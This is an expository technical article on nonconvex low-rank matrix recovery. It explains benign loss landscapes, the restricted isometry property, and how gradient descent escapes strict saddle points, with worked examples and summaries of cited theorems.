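# Why gradient descent succeeds at nonconvex matrix recovery: the shape of the loss or the behaviour of the algorithm

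## The question and the terms it needs

Low-rank matrix recovery is the problem of reconstructing a whole matrix from a limited number of measurements, using the knowledge that the matrix has low rank. The rank counts the independent patterns needed to build all the rows. In a matrix of rank one, every row is a multiple of a single row, as here:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 |

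This matrix equals xxᵀ for the vector x = (1, 2, 3), so the entry in row i and column j is xᵢxⱼ. Someone who knows that the matrix has this form can recover all of it from the first row. The first entry gives x₁ = 1 or −1, the other two then determine x₂ and x₃, and both choices of sign give the same matrix. The diagonal (1, 4, 9) is not enough, because it doesn't determine the relative signs of x₁, x₂ and x₃, and four different matrices fit it. The first row and the diagonal each provide three measurements, so the kind of measurement matters as well as the number.

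The unknown matrix M*, called the ground truth, has rank r*. Each measurement is a number yᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, M*⟩, where Aᵢ is a known matrix and the bracket means "multiply entry by entry and add up". 𝒜 stands for the whole list of measurements, so y = 𝒜(M*) when there is no error. The survey by Chi, Lu and Chen (2018), *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization*, covers the main forms of the problem. In matrix sensing, the Aᵢ are general matrices, often random ones. In matrix completion, each Aᵢ picks out one entry, as when a film service tries to predict every user's ratings from the few it has. In phase retrieval, each measurement is a square, (aᵢᵀx)², as in X-ray crystallography, where the data are the intensities of diffracted waves.

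### The factored loss

The usual approach writes the candidate matrix as a product of thin factors and adjusts the factors until the predicted measurements match the real ones. If M* is symmetric and positive semidefinite (that is, of the form XXᵀ), this means minimising

f(X) = ‖𝒜(XXᵀ) − y‖² = Σᵢ (⟨Aᵢ, XXᵀ⟩ − yᵢ)²

over matrices X with n rows and r columns. For a general rectangular matrix, UVᵀ takes the place of XXᵀ. The function f is the factored loss, which optimisation researchers also call the Burer-Monteiro formulation, and r is the search rank. A factor with r larger than r* is overparameterised. That happens a lot in practice, since the true rank is often unknown and a cautious user guesses high.

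The factored loss is not convex. A convex function's value at the midpoint of two points never exceeds the average of its values at those points. But X and −X give the same product XXᵀ, so if one fits perfectly the other does too, and their midpoint is the zero matrix, which fits badly. The smallest case has one unknown number and the measurement x² = 1. The loss is then (x² − 1)², which is 0 at both 1 and −1 but 1 at their midpoint. The factored loss is a polynomial of degree four, and finding the global minimum of such polynomials is NP-hard in the worst case (Ma, 2020, *Why Do Local Methods Solve Nonconvex Problems?*).

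A convex alternative exists. It searches over the full matrix M and adds a penalty on the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, which pushes the solution towards low rank:

minimise ½‖𝒜(M) − y‖² + λ‖M‖ₙᵤ꜀

Every local minimum of this convex program is global, and for well-behaved measurements its solution has the best possible statistical error up to a constant, as McRae and Zhang (2026) recount in *Sharp recovery and landscape guarantees for the nonconvex matrix LASSO*. But the program has to solve for all d₁d₂ entries of a d₁ × d₂ matrix, while the two factors together have only r(d₁ + d₂). For a square matrix with 10,000 rows and a search rank of 10, that means 100 million unknowns instead of 200,000. Chi and colleagues add that the computation needed for the convex approach often grows at least as the cube of the matrix size. People with large problems therefore run a descent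 method on the factored loss, and they recover M* far more often than worst-case theory would lead them to expect.

### Descent, and the points where it can stop

Gradient descent starts from some X₀ and repeats the update Xₜ₊₁ = Xₜ − η∇f(Xₜ), where η is the step size. Gradient flow is the limit as η → 0, the curve that solves Ẋ = −∇f(X). It is convenient for proofs because it has no step size.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses only a random part of the sum at each step. With batch size one, it draws a single measurement i and moves down the gradient of that one term, (⟨Aᵢ, XXᵀ⟩ − yᵢ)². On average these moves follow the full gradient, and the scatter around the average is the sampling noise. If the measurements are exact, every term and its gradient are zero at the ground truth, so the noise vanishes there. At a bad minimum, the single-term gradients add up to zero but need not each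 be zero, so SGD can keep moving.

A point where the full gradient is zero is a critical point, and plain gradient descent started exactly on one never leaves. What sort of point it is depends largely on the curvature, which the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) records. Chi and colleagues give an example small enough to list every critical point. Take the 2 × 2 matrix M with 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 off it, observe all of it, and look for its best rank-one approximation by minimising ¼‖xxᵀ − M‖². There are five critical points:

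- Two global minima, at about (0.87, −0.87) and its negative, with loss 0.0625.
- Two saddles, at (0.5, 0.5) and its negative, with loss 0.5625. The loss rises along the line from the origin through the point and falls in the perpendicular direction.
- The origin, with loss 0.625, where the loss falls in every direction.

A strict saddle is a critical point with at least one direction of negative curvature. By this convention the origin also counts as a strict saddle, since a descent method can leave it along such a direction. A spurious local minimum is a local minimum whose loss is higher than the global minimum, and this example has none.

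The remaining term, second-order critical point, causes most of the confusion. It means a point where the gradient is zero and no direction has negative curvature. Every local minimum is such a point, but the converse is false. Ma gives the example x₁² + x₂³. At the origin, the gradient is zero and the curvature is positive along the first axis and zero along the second, but a small step towards negative x₂ lowers the function. The decrease is cubic, so it does not show up in the second derivatives there.

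The distinction matters because general guarantees for scalable descent methods establish only convergence to a second-order critical point. A useful theorem about the loss therefore has to rule out all bad second-order critical points, including any that are not local minima. The standard term for a loss that meets this condition is a *benign landscape*, meaning that every second-order critical point is a global minimum that recovers M*, or, with noisy data, lies close to M*. *Stable Recovery and Benign Overparameterized Landscapes for Phase Retrieval* (2026) uses this strict definition and adds that every other critical point must have a direction of negative curvature.

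Some authors use "benign" more loosely, to mean only that the loss has no bad local minima, which is a much weaker property. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) study tree tensor networks, a family of models that generalises products of matrices. They prove that every minimum-norm local minimum of the loss is global whenever the model can represent the target exactly. Yet the family includes parity functions, which test whether the number of ones in the input is odd or even, and gradient descent cannot learn these in polynomial time. They suggest that the difficulty can come from degenerate saddles, where second derivatives do not reveal a direction of descent. The polynomial-time guarantees for escaping saddles cover only strict ones.

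The *basin of attraction* of a point is the set of starting points from which an algorithm converges to it. For gradient flow on (x² − 1)², the basin of 1 is all positive numbers and the basin of −1 is all negative numbers, while a start at x = 0 stays there. Basins depend on the algorithm as well as the loss, since a longer step can carry the iterate across a boundary that gradient flow would not cross. For a deterministic method with a random start, the probability of failure is the probability of starting outside the basins of the correct solutions.

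### How evenly the measurements stretch

Whether the factored loss is benign depends on the measurements, and the usual yardstick is the restricted isometry property (RIP). The operator 𝒜 has this property at rank k with constant δ, where δ is at least 0 and less than 1, if, after a suitable rescaling,

(1 − δ)‖E‖² ≤ ‖𝒜(E)‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖E‖²

for every matrix E of rank at most k. Here ‖E‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The relevant E is the error XXᵀ − M*, which has rank at most r + r*. With exact data the loss equals ‖𝒜(E)‖², so a small δ makes the loss nearly the same as the squared distance between the candidate and the truth. When r = r*, minimising that distance over X is a problem with no spurious local minima.

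The same information can be expressed as the restricted condition number κ = (1 + δ)/(1 − δ). It bounds the ratio of the largest to the smallest factor by which the measurements stretch low-rank matrices, and multiplying all the measurements by a constant does not change it. Perfect measurements have δ = 0 and κ = 1; δ = 1/5 corresponds to κ = 3/2, and δ = 1/2 to κ = 3.

RIP is a demanding assumption. Dense random measurement matrices satisfy it when there are enough of them, but McRae (2026), in *Low-rank matrix recovery landscapes beyond RIP with application to rank-one measurements*, points out that they are burdensome to generate, store and use, and that many practical measurements do not satisfy RIP. In matrix completion, a matrix whose only nonzero entry is unobserved has rank one but produces measurements that are all zero, so RIP fails for every δ below 1.

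### What the 2018 paper asked

In 2018 the best guarantees of this type needed δ below 1/5 at rank 2r, with the search rank equal to the true rank. In *How Much Restricted Isometry is Needed In Nonconvex Matrix Recovery?*, Zhang, Sojoudi and colleagues (2018) called the equivalent condition, κ < 3/2, near-perfect by the standards of linear algebra, and noted that deterministic linear maps from real applications usually have κ between 100 and 10,000. SGD often worked well outside the guaranteed range, and they wrote that it was unclear whether its success was due to "the inexistence of spurious local minima, or to some global property of SGD".

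Only the first half of that alternative is precise. The phrase "global properties" could refer to at least three distinct mechanisms, and the works cited for it are mostly about how well models trained with SGD perform on new data, not about finding M*.

On one reading, the algorithm succeeds because of sampling noise. Bad minima exist and the iterate may fall into one, but the randomness of the single-measurement steps moves it out. This reading is closest to the 2018 paper, which reports a common conjecture that SGD does well because it can "avoid and escape" spurious local minima. Avoiding and escaping are different, since a method can avoid a minimum without being able to escape it.

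Gradient descent can avoid bad regions of the loss without any randomness in its steps. Even if there are many such regions, the path from a particular start may never enter them. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) proves a result of this kind for latent factor models (low-rank models of data tables) with missing entries. Given a good enough starting point, the iterates of gradient descent stay inside a region where the loss is well curved, although nothing in the algorithm forces them to.

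The third mechanism is selection among equally good fits. If there are few measurements and the factor has spare columns, many matrices can reach zero loss, and only one of them is M*. If an algorithm still ends at M*, the loss alone cannot explain why. This effect is usually called implicit regularisation, though some papers, including *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*, also use the term for staying on a good path. Josz (2026), in *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent*, remarks that the term has no formal definition and says the effect can be achieved by choosing the starting point carefully or by preventing convergence to certain solutions.

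Least squares is an example of the first route. The solutions of x₁ + x₂ = 2 form a line, and all have zero loss. Gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), the shortest solution, but from (1, −1) it ends at (2, 0). Josz illustrates the second route with (xy − 1)², whose minima form the curve xy = 1. Gradient flow keeps x² − y² constant, so the starting point determines where on the curve it ends. Normalised gradient descent, which fixes the length of each step in advance, does not keep x² − y² constant. If the steps shrink slowly enough, it ends at (1, 1) or (−1, −1) from almost every starting point. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) describes the corresponding claim for matrix recovery, that gradient flow started near zero tends towards low-rank matrices.

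However, selection cannot be the answer in the setting where the question arose, because any X with zero loss there already satisfies XXᵀ = M*. This holds whenever the data are exact, the search rank equals the true rank r, and 𝒜 satisfies RIP at rank 2r with any δ below 1.

### How to tell the explanations apart

If the landscape is benign, any method that reliably leaves strict saddles must succeed from any start, whether it is SGD, full gradient descent with an occasional random nudge, or a Newton-type method that uses the Hessian. The start, batch size and step size can change how long the run takes, sometimes enormously, but not where it ends, provided the steps are small enough for the method to converge. A single run that settles at a wrong second-order critical point shows that the landscape is not benign for that instance. The algorithmic explanations all predict that success depends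 on some detail of the run, but they differ on which one.

| Explanation | What should change the outcome | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Benign landscape | The measurements themselves | Start, batch size, choice of saddle-escaping method |
| Sampling noise | Replacing SGD with full-batch descent from the same starts; altering the step size | Starting inside a bad basin, if the noise is strong enough |
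| Favourable path | Moving the start | Replacing SGD with full-batch descent from the same good start |
| Selection among fits | The size of the start, or the update rule | The final loss, which is zero whether or not the run recovers M* |

A benign landscape is enough for success, but a spurious minimum does not imply failure, because its basin may be small or runs from the usual starting points may miss it. In the smallest counterexample of Zhang and colleagues, randomly started SGD fails in about 12% of trials. McRae and Zhang describe the same gap in the theory. Landscape theorems apply to general algorithms, but their proofs have to rule out bad points that a particular run might never come near. Theorems about one algorithm don't have to rule out those points and can also give explicit rates of convergence, but they often require a stricter condition on δ and a simplified algorithm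 that doesn't quite match what people run.

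## Gaussian measurements: a loss with no spurious local minima

In the easiest version of the problem, every entry of M* is known, and the task is only to find a factor X with XXᵀ = M*. A standard eigenvalue routine does this directly, so gradient descent isn't needed. But the loss is simple enough that one can find all its critical points by hand. Gaussian measurements, where every entry of every Aᵢ is drawn independently from a normal distribution, produce a slightly distorted version of that loss.

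### Every entry observed

Start with rank one, so that M* = zzᵀ for some nonzero vector z. Expanding the square gives

f(x) = ‖xxᵀ − zzᵀ‖² = ‖x‖⁴ − 2(zᵀx)² + ‖z‖⁴

and differentiating gives

∇f(x) = 4‖x‖²x − 4(zᵀx)z.

At a critical point, ‖x‖²x = (zᵀx)z. One solution is x = 0. If x is not zero, the left side is a nonzero multiple of x and the right side is a multiple of z, so x = cz for some nonzero number c. Substituting this back gives c³ = c, so c is 1 or −1. The only critical points are therefore 0, z and −z.

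The Hessian is

∇²f(x) = 4‖x‖²I + 8xxᵀ − 4zzᵀ.

At z and −z this equals 4‖z‖²I + 4zzᵀ, which is positive in every direction, and the loss there is zero. At the origin only −4zzᵀ remains. The curvature along z is −4‖z‖², and perpendicular to z it is zero, so the origin is a strict saddle. (The 2 × 2 example in the previous section had two more saddles because its matrix had a second eigenvalue. As that eigenvalue shrinks to zero, they slide into the origin.)

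A loss with only good critical points could still have long, nearly flat stretches where descent stalls. Li, Lu and colleagues (2016) rule this out in *Symmetry, Saddle Points, and Global Optimization Landscape of Nonconvex Matrix Factorization* by dividing the whole space into three regions. Within half the length of z from the origin, the loss has a direction of substantial negative curvature. Close to z or −z, it is strongly convex. Everywhere else, the size of the gradient stays above a fixed positive value.

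Rank r works in much the same way. The gradient becomes 4(XXᵀ − M*)X, and it vanishes when XXᵀ agrees with M* on every direction in the column space of X. A critical point therefore contains some of the eigenvectors of M*, each with exactly the right weight, and omits the others. If M* has rank two with eigenvalues 4 and 1, there are four cases:

| Eigenvectors present in X | Loss | Most negative curvature |
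|---|---|---|
| Neither | 17 | −16 |
| Only the one with eigenvalue 1 | 16 | −16 |
| Only the one with eigenvalue 4 | 1 | −4 |
| Both | 0 | none |

The negative curvature comes from eigenvectors that X is missing. If X omits an eigenvector v with eigenvalue λ, it has rank below r, so we can rotate its columns to make one of them zero without changing XXᵀ. Replacing that zero column with tv changes the loss by −2λt² + t⁴, so the curvature at t = 0 is −4λ.

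When r is greater than one, the minima are no longer isolated, because XR fits as well as X for any r × r rotation R. Li and colleagues prove that the loss is then nonconvex in every neighbourhood of a global minimum. A benign landscape is therefore a much weaker property than convexity, even near a minimum.

### Why a subset of measurements changes little

Suppose only the measurements are available, and let E = XXᵀ − M* be the error. If δ is small, the measured loss ‖𝒜(E)‖² is close to the full loss ‖E‖². Since the full loss has no spurious local minima, the measured loss should have none either. Zhang and colleagues call this the norm-preserving argument.

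As it stands that is too quick. Two functions can be close in value everywhere while one of them has small ripples, and each ripple can hold a local minimum. The proof has to control the derivatives as well, and it can do so because the loss is a quadratic function of E. Ge, Jin and Zheng (2017), in *No Spurious Local Minima in Nonconvex Low Rank Problems*, do it with a single direction, the straight line from X to the nearest correct factor. (This is the case r = r*.)

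1. Among all the factors that reproduce M*, let Z be the one closest to X, and write Δ = X − Z. Picking the closest one matters. If x lies near −z, the right target is −z, and the line to z would be useless.

2. Moving from X to X + tΔ changes the error from E to E + t(E + ΔΔᵀ) + t²ΔΔᵀ. This is just the expansion of the product (X + tΔ)(X + tΔ)ᵀ, and negative t moves towards Z.

3. At a critical point, the first derivative of the loss along this line is zero, which means that ⟨𝒜(E), 𝒜(ΔΔᵀ)⟩ = −‖𝒜(E)‖². Putting this into the second derivative gives

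   curvature along Δ = 2‖𝒜(ΔΔᵀ)‖² − 6‖𝒜(E)‖².

   There is no approximation so far. The formula holds for any linear measurements, good or bad.

4. Geometry supplies the inequality ‖ΔΔᵀ‖² ≤ 2‖E‖². For rank one, the two sides are equal when x is perpendicular to z and has the same length.

5. Both ΔΔᵀ and E have rank at most 2r, so RIP at rank 2r applies to each. The first term in the curvature is at most 4(1 + δ)‖E‖² and the second is at least 6(1 − δ)‖E‖², so

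   curvature along Δ ≤ −2(1 − 5δ)‖E‖².

If δ is below 1/5, the right-hand side is negative whenever E is not zero. Every critical point that fails to recover M* then has a direction of negative curvature, so it is a strict saddle. In terms of the restricted condition number, the requirement is 2κ < 3. The 3 comes from the curvature formula and the 2 from the geometric inequality. Setting δ = 0 gives the result for full observation, for every rank.

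This threshold is lower than necessary because the proof considers the loss along only one line and assumes the worst case RIP allows for both terms at once. Later work raised the threshold to 1/2, which is the best possible when r = r*.

### The theorem and what it gives an algorithm

Bhojanapalli, Neyshabur and Srebro (2016) established the result a year before this proof, in *Global Optimality of Local Search for Low Rank Matrix Recovery*. They proved that if the data are exact and 𝒜 satisfies RIP at rank 2r with δ below 1/5, every local minimum X of the factored loss satisfies XXᵀ = M*. Ge and colleagues state their version for δ = 1/10, but the last inequality above holds for any δ below 1/5, and Zhang and colleagues quote the theorem with that bound.

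The 2016 proof is longer and uses the two conditions separately. If the gradient is zero, the part of the error inside the column space of X is at most δ times the whole error, whereas under full observation it was zero. Any large error must therefore lie mostly outside that space, and the curvature condition rules this out.

Any algorithm that converges to a second-order critical point therefore recovers M* from any starting point. Ge and colleagues list SGD, trust-region methods and cubic regularisation (a Newton-type method) among the algorithms with such a guarantee, and show that the number of steps grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy required. For this they need a version of the theorem that tolerates small errors, since in practice a run stops when the gradient is small but not exactly zero. In that version, with the loss halved and δ = 1/10, a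 point whose gradient has size at most ε either has a direction with curvature below −0.2σ or lies within 20ε/σ of a correct factor, where σ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of M*.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues also prove that "stochastic gradient descent" from a random start converges to a correct factor in polynomially many steps. The name is misleading here because their update uses the gradient of the full sum over all measurements, never a random subset. The update then adds a small random vector and, if necessary, pulls the result back into a ball of fixed radius. The added noise has the same strength everywhere, including at M*, and the proof uses it only to push the iterate off saddles.

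With noisy data, exact recovery is impossible, but the same reasoning shows that all local minima lie close to M* if δ is small enough. When a rectangular matrix is factored as UVᵀ, doubling U and halving V leaves the product unchanged, so the factors can become badly unbalanced without affecting the loss. Ge and colleagues therefore add a penalty on ‖UᵀU − VᵀV‖², stack U on top of V to form one tall factor, and apply the symmetric argument to that factor. This reduction doubles the constant, so they require δ = 1/20 instead of the 1/10 in the symmetric theorem.

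### How many Gaussian measurements are enough

A d₁ × d₂ matrix of rank r has r(d₁ + d₂ − r) degrees of freedom. Candès and Plan (2010) point out in *Tight oracle bounds for low-rank matrix recovery* that with fewer measurements than this, there are always two different matrices of rank r that give identical data, so no method can tell them apart. They also prove that Gaussian measurements come within a constant factor of this limit. For any δ between 0 and 1, there is a constant D such that Dnr Gaussian measurements satisfy RIP at rank r with constant δ with very high probability, where n is the larger dimension. The same holds if the measurement entries are instead +1 or −1 with equal probability.

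For a fixed matrix E, ‖𝒜(E)‖² is an average of m squared normal variables, and the probability that it differs from ‖E‖² by more than a given percentage falls exponentially in m. RIP requires the two to be close for all of the infinitely many low-rank matrices at once. But a finite grid of about exp(Cnr) matrices, for some constant C, comes close to every low-rank matrix of unit size. If m is a large enough multiple of nr, the failure probability for one matrix remains small even when multiplied by the number of matrices in the grid.

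The constant is large. The symmetric matrices of rank at most 2r include a linear space of dimension about nr, consisting of all ZWᵀ + WZᵀ with Z fixed. On a fixed space of dimension d, a standard result about random matrices says that m Gaussian measurements multiply squared sizes by factors ranging from about (1 − √(d/m))² to (1 + √(d/m))². The 1/5 theorem requires the ratio of the largest factor to the smallest to be below 3/2, which takes m of about 98d. The theorem therefore needs at least about 98nr measurements, and even the best possible threshold, δ = 1/2, needs about 14nr.

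For a symmetric matrix with 10,000 rows and rank 10, 98nr is 9.8 million measurements, roughly a fifth of the 50 million distinct entries. For 100 rows and rank 10, it is 98,000 measurements of a matrix with only 5,050 distinct entries, and 5,050 independent exact measurements would be enough to determine the matrix by ordinary linear algebra. The guarantee has the right dependence on n and r, but it is useful only when n is at least about 200 times r.

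### Measurements that are not nearly uniform

The condition is much harder to meet when the measurements are not random. The theorem needs κ below 1.5, but the range that Zhang and colleagues gave for practical deterministic measurements starts at κ = 100. At that value, the upper bound on the curvature in step 5 is a large positive number, so it does not rule out spurious local minima. Norm preservation alone cannot determine whether such minima exist for these measurements. Since the threshold cannot go above κ = 3, no refinement of a proof based only on RIP at r = r* will cover them.

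Another approach is to require evenness on fewer matrices. In April 2026, McRae and Zhang limited their survey of earlier results to those that assume RIP, saying that the theory for problems without it was weaker or hard to compare. In September, McRae narrowed the gap between theory with and without RIP, with measurements of the form Aᵢ = aᵢbᵢᵀ as the main application. Each such measurement is the number aᵢᵀM*bᵢ. For a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns, storing aᵢ and bᵢ takes 20,000 numbers, while storing a dense Aᵢ takes 100 million.

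Rank-one measurements break RIP because 𝒜 stretches A₁, itself a rank-one matrix, much more than it stretches a typical low-rank matrix. When 𝒜 is applied to A₁, the first measurement alone is ‖A₁‖², so 𝒜 multiplies the squared size of A₁ by at least ‖A₁‖², which is about d₁d₂ for Gaussian vectors. For a typical low-rank matrix, the factor is only about m. The condition number is therefore at least about d₁d₂/m, which is 10 for a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix with 10 million measurements. With dense Gaussian measurements, 𝒜 stretches A₁ just as much, but A₁ then has full rank, and RIP constrains only low-rank matrices.

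McRae keeps the lower bound for all errors M − M* with M of rank at most r, so that no wrong candidate can look almost perfect. The upper bound, however, need only hold on the tangent space at M*. This is the set of first-order changes to M* that do not raise its rank. For M* = zzᵀ, it consists of the matrices zwᵀ + wzᵀ. If α is the lower stretching factor and β the upper one on the tangent space, the theorem requires

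β/α < 6/(√5 + 2) ≈ 1.42.

Every second-order critical point then lies close to M*, and with exact data and no penalty term it recovers M* exactly.

The change in the proof is small. In the argument above, the troublesome term was ‖𝒜(ΔΔᵀ)‖², because ΔΔᵀ can happen to line up with one of the measurement matrices. But E is the sum of ΔΔᵀ and ΔZᵀ + ZΔᵀ, and the second of these always lies in the tangent space. With exact data, one can use the zero-gradient condition to rewrite the inequality that a second-order critical point must satisfy, from

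‖𝒜(ΔΔᵀ)‖² ≥ 3‖𝒜(E)‖²

to

‖𝒜(ΔZᵀ + ZΔᵀ)‖² ≥ 6‖𝒜(E)‖².

McRae then shows that ‖ΔZᵀ + ZΔᵀ‖² is at most √5 + 2, or about 4.24, times ‖E‖², which gives the threshold. This helps because M* fixes the tangent space before anyone draws the random vectors, so no single measurement overlaps with it much. For the 10,000 × 10,000 matrix with true rank 10, the squared size of the overlap is on the order of r*(d₁ + d₂) = 200,000, compared with 100 million for the whole of Aᵢ.

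For random rank-one measurements, this gives a benign landscape with high probability once m exceeds a constant times r(d₁ + d₂) log(d₁ + d₂). When r is close to r*, this number of measurements is within a logarithmic factor of the fewest any method could use. Earlier guarantees for gradient descent on this problem required a carefully computed starting point, the exact value of r*, and a number of measurements that grew faster with the rank than necessary.

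McRae's theorem does not cover some important cases. It requires the vectors aᵢ and bᵢ to be independent, which excludes phase retrieval, where aᵢ = bᵢ. It also excludes matrix completion, because a wrong candidate can differ from M* almost entirely in unobserved entries, and then the lower bound fails. The theorem allows measurements that are very uneven away from the tangent space, but its ratio of 1.42 is no looser than 1.5, so there is still no guarantee for an operator that stretches some tangent directions a hundred times more than others.

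### Testing the explanation

If the landscape alone accounts for success, neither the starting point nor added noise should affect where gradient descent ends. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested this on 100 × 100 matrices with ranks from 1 to 20. They ran gradient descent with and without a little added noise, each from a random start and from a start computed by singular value decomposition (SVD), which is usually much closer to M*. They repeated each setting 20 times. All four variants began to succeed at about m = 2nr, and the researchers saw no significant difference between them.

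They took this as a sign that the loss has no spurious minima from 2nr measurements on. The experiment can't show that much, because 20 runs could easily miss a bad minimum with a small basin. By the estimate above, κ is also around 30 at that point, far beyond any threshold based on RIP. The results do count against a special role for the start or the noise, since removing either one made recovery no worse.

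With several times more measurements, the theorems apply, and the shape of the loss fully explains why descent ends at M*. The loss has no bad minima, so SGD needs no special ability to avoid or escape them. It only has to escape strict saddles, which full-batch gradient descent can also do.

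## How gradient methods leave saddle points

In a benign landscape with exact data, every critical point that is not a correct answer is a strict saddle. The remaining danger is that a run stops at a saddle, or stays near one for too long. The simplest example is

f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁² − x₂²)/2,

whose only critical point is the origin, with curvature 1 along x₁ and −1 along x₂. With step size 0.1, each step of gradient descent multiplies x₁ by 0.9 and x₂ by 1.1. From (1, 10⁻¹⁰), it takes 242 steps to bring x₂ to 1. From (1, 0), x₂ stays at zero and the run converges to the saddle.

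The slow run appears to have converged long before it does. At step 115, both coordinates are below 6 × 10⁻⁶ and the gradient has length about 8 × 10⁻⁶. A program that stops once this length falls below 10⁻⁵ would return the saddle.

A random start is very unlikely to be this bad. If x₂ starts uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the probability that it is still below 1 in size after t steps is 1.1⁻ᵗ. The average wait is 11 steps, and a wait of 242 steps or more happens about once in ten billion runs.

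### Random starts and strict saddles

In this example, the starting points that converge to the saddle form a line, which has no area. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) proves that, for strict saddles in general, the set of such starting points has zero volume. The proof assumes that the gradient is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that it changes by at most L times the distance moved, and that the step size η is below 1/L.

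One step of gradient descent is a map g(x) = x − η∇f(x). Near a strict saddle, g acts approximately as the matrix I − η∇²f, which stretches every direction of negative curvature. By the stable manifold theorem, a standard result about dynamical systems, all points whose iterates stay near the saddle forever lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, so this surface has zero volume. A distant starting point that converges to the saddle must reach the surface after some number of steps k. Because η is below 1/L, g has a smooth inverse, so the set of points that reach the surface in k steps also has zero volume. The union of these sets over all k still has zero volume, so a random starting point converges to the saddle with probability zero.

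The factored loss doesn't quite meet these conditions. It is a polynomial of degree four, so its gradient has no single Lipschitz constant over the whole space. Its saddles also come in continuous families. For example, when M* has rank two, the saddles that contain only one of its eigenvectors form a circle of rotated copies. In *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016), Panageas and Piliouras allowed such families and required the Lipschitz condition only on a region the iterates never leave. In *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (2025), Musat and Boumal dropped the Lipschitz condition and proved the result for almost every constant step size. They also proved it for a line search, which chooses each step by trial, provided the method stops resetting the step size once the gradient is small.

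Under RIP, the factored loss grows without bound as X does, so gradient descent with small enough steps stays in a bounded region and converges. If the landscape is benign, gradient descent from a random start therefore converges to M* with probability one, even without noise in the steps. But the argument does not bound how long this takes.

### A chain of saddles

Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, constructed a smooth function on which gradient descent takes exponential time from ordinary random starts. It passes a series of saddles and leaves each one along a new coordinate. While it is near one saddle, the coordinates it needs to escape later saddles keep shrinking.

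Suppose that every coordinate in the first example starts at 0.1, is multiplied by 0.9 per step until its turn comes, and is then multiplied by 1.1 per step until it reaches 1. The first four waits are 25, 52, 110 and 231 steps, and the tenth is about 20,000. If a small random kick at each saddle restores the next coordinate to about 0.01, no wait exceeds 49 steps.

In the construction of Du and colleagues, each saddle multiplies the number of steps taken so far by at least (L + γ)/γ, where L measures the upward curvature and γ the downward curvature. Their proof uses L = e and γ = 1, which gives a factor of about 3.7. Gradient descent therefore needs at least 136,000 steps with 10 variables and about 70 billion with 20. They join the quadratic pieces of the function smoothly and add mirror images, so the result covers starting points drawn uniformly from the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ, where d is the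 number of variables. With probability one, plain gradient descent stays at least a fixed distance from every local minimum for a number of steps exponential in d. Gradient descent with occasional random perturbations gets close to a local minimum in polynomial time, with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵈ.

This function's minima lie outside the region from which the starting points are drawn, and Du and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent can be equally slow when the minima lie inside it. Zuo (2020), in *Notes on Worst-case Inefficiency of Gradient Descent Even in R^2*, describes a similar delay for a function of two variables, so such delays do not require many dimensions.

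Matrix problems can also produce a series of saddles. *Direction-Magnitude Decomposition for Low-Rank Matrix Optimization* (2026) reports a run on a rank-three matrix in which the error falls in stages, separated by plateaus. The algorithm is near a saddle during each plateau, and the later plateaus last longer. The paper's algorithm differs from plain gradient descent, which also tends to find the eigenvectors one after another when it starts near zero.

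But the waits need not compound as they do in the exponential construction. Suppose M* has eigenvalues 4 and 1, every entry is known, and X has two columns and starts near zero. The gradient is 4(XXᵀ − M*)X, so the component along the first eigenvector grows by a factor of about 1 + 16η per step and the component along the second by about 1 + 4η. Once X contains the first eigenvector, one of its columns is still nearly zero after a suitable rotation, and the second component keeps growing in that column at the same rate. Finding the second eigenvector therefore takes about four times as long as finding the first, counted from the start of the run. The delay depends on the eigenvalues and does not grow exponentially with the number of saddles.

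### Adding noise on purpose

*Escaping From Saddle Points* (Ge, Huang and colleagues, 2015) gave the first polynomial-time guarantee for a form of SGD. The method adds a vector of fixed length and uniformly random direction to every stochastic gradient. This noise only has to start the movement away from the saddle, because the gradient then amplifies it. In the first example, after a push of 10⁻⁴ from x₂ = 0, x₂ reaches 1 in 97 more steps.

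The theorem assumes a bounded loss whose gradient and Hessian are both Lipschitz, and stochastic gradients that stay within a fixed distance of the true gradient. Every point must also have a sizeable gradient, have clearly negative curvature in some direction, or lie near a local minimum around which the loss is strongly convex. Noisy SGD then comes within about √η of some local minimum in about 1/η² steps, up to factors that include a polynomial in the dimension d. The added noise is unnecessary if the sampling noise already has enough variance in every direction.

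The strong convexity condition excludes the factored loss when r is greater than one, since the loss is flat along rotations of X. Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, use a weaker condition that allows this. Near a minimum, the negative gradient only has to point sufficiently towards the nearest correct factor. Their algorithm uses exact gradients and adds a random vector, drawn uniformly from a small ball, when the gradient is small and there has been no recent kick. It finds a point with

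‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ ε and all curvatures at least −√(ρε)

in about ℓ(f(x₀) − f*)/ε² steps, times a factor of order log⁴ d. Here ℓ and ρ are the Lipschitz constants of the gradient and the Hessian, and f* is the minimum loss. Ordinary gradient descent has the same bound, without the logarithms, for the easier task of finding a small gradient.

The proof shows that the starting points from which descent stays stuck form a thin layer across the ball. If two points in the ball differ only along the direction of most negative curvature, and are not extremely close together, at least one of them escapes. In d dimensions, a random kick has only about 1/√d of its length along any particular direction, but exponential growth makes up for this in few steps. With a million variables, that component is about a thousand times smaller than the kick, which adds 73 steps if it grows by a factor of 1.1 per step.

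For a fully observed matrix of rank r, Jin and colleagues prove that their method reaches the correct factor even when it starts at X = 0, which is a saddle point. The number of steps to get near the answer is of order r·q⁴, up to logarithmic factors, where q is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of M*. They suspect the fourth power comes from their general-purpose proof.

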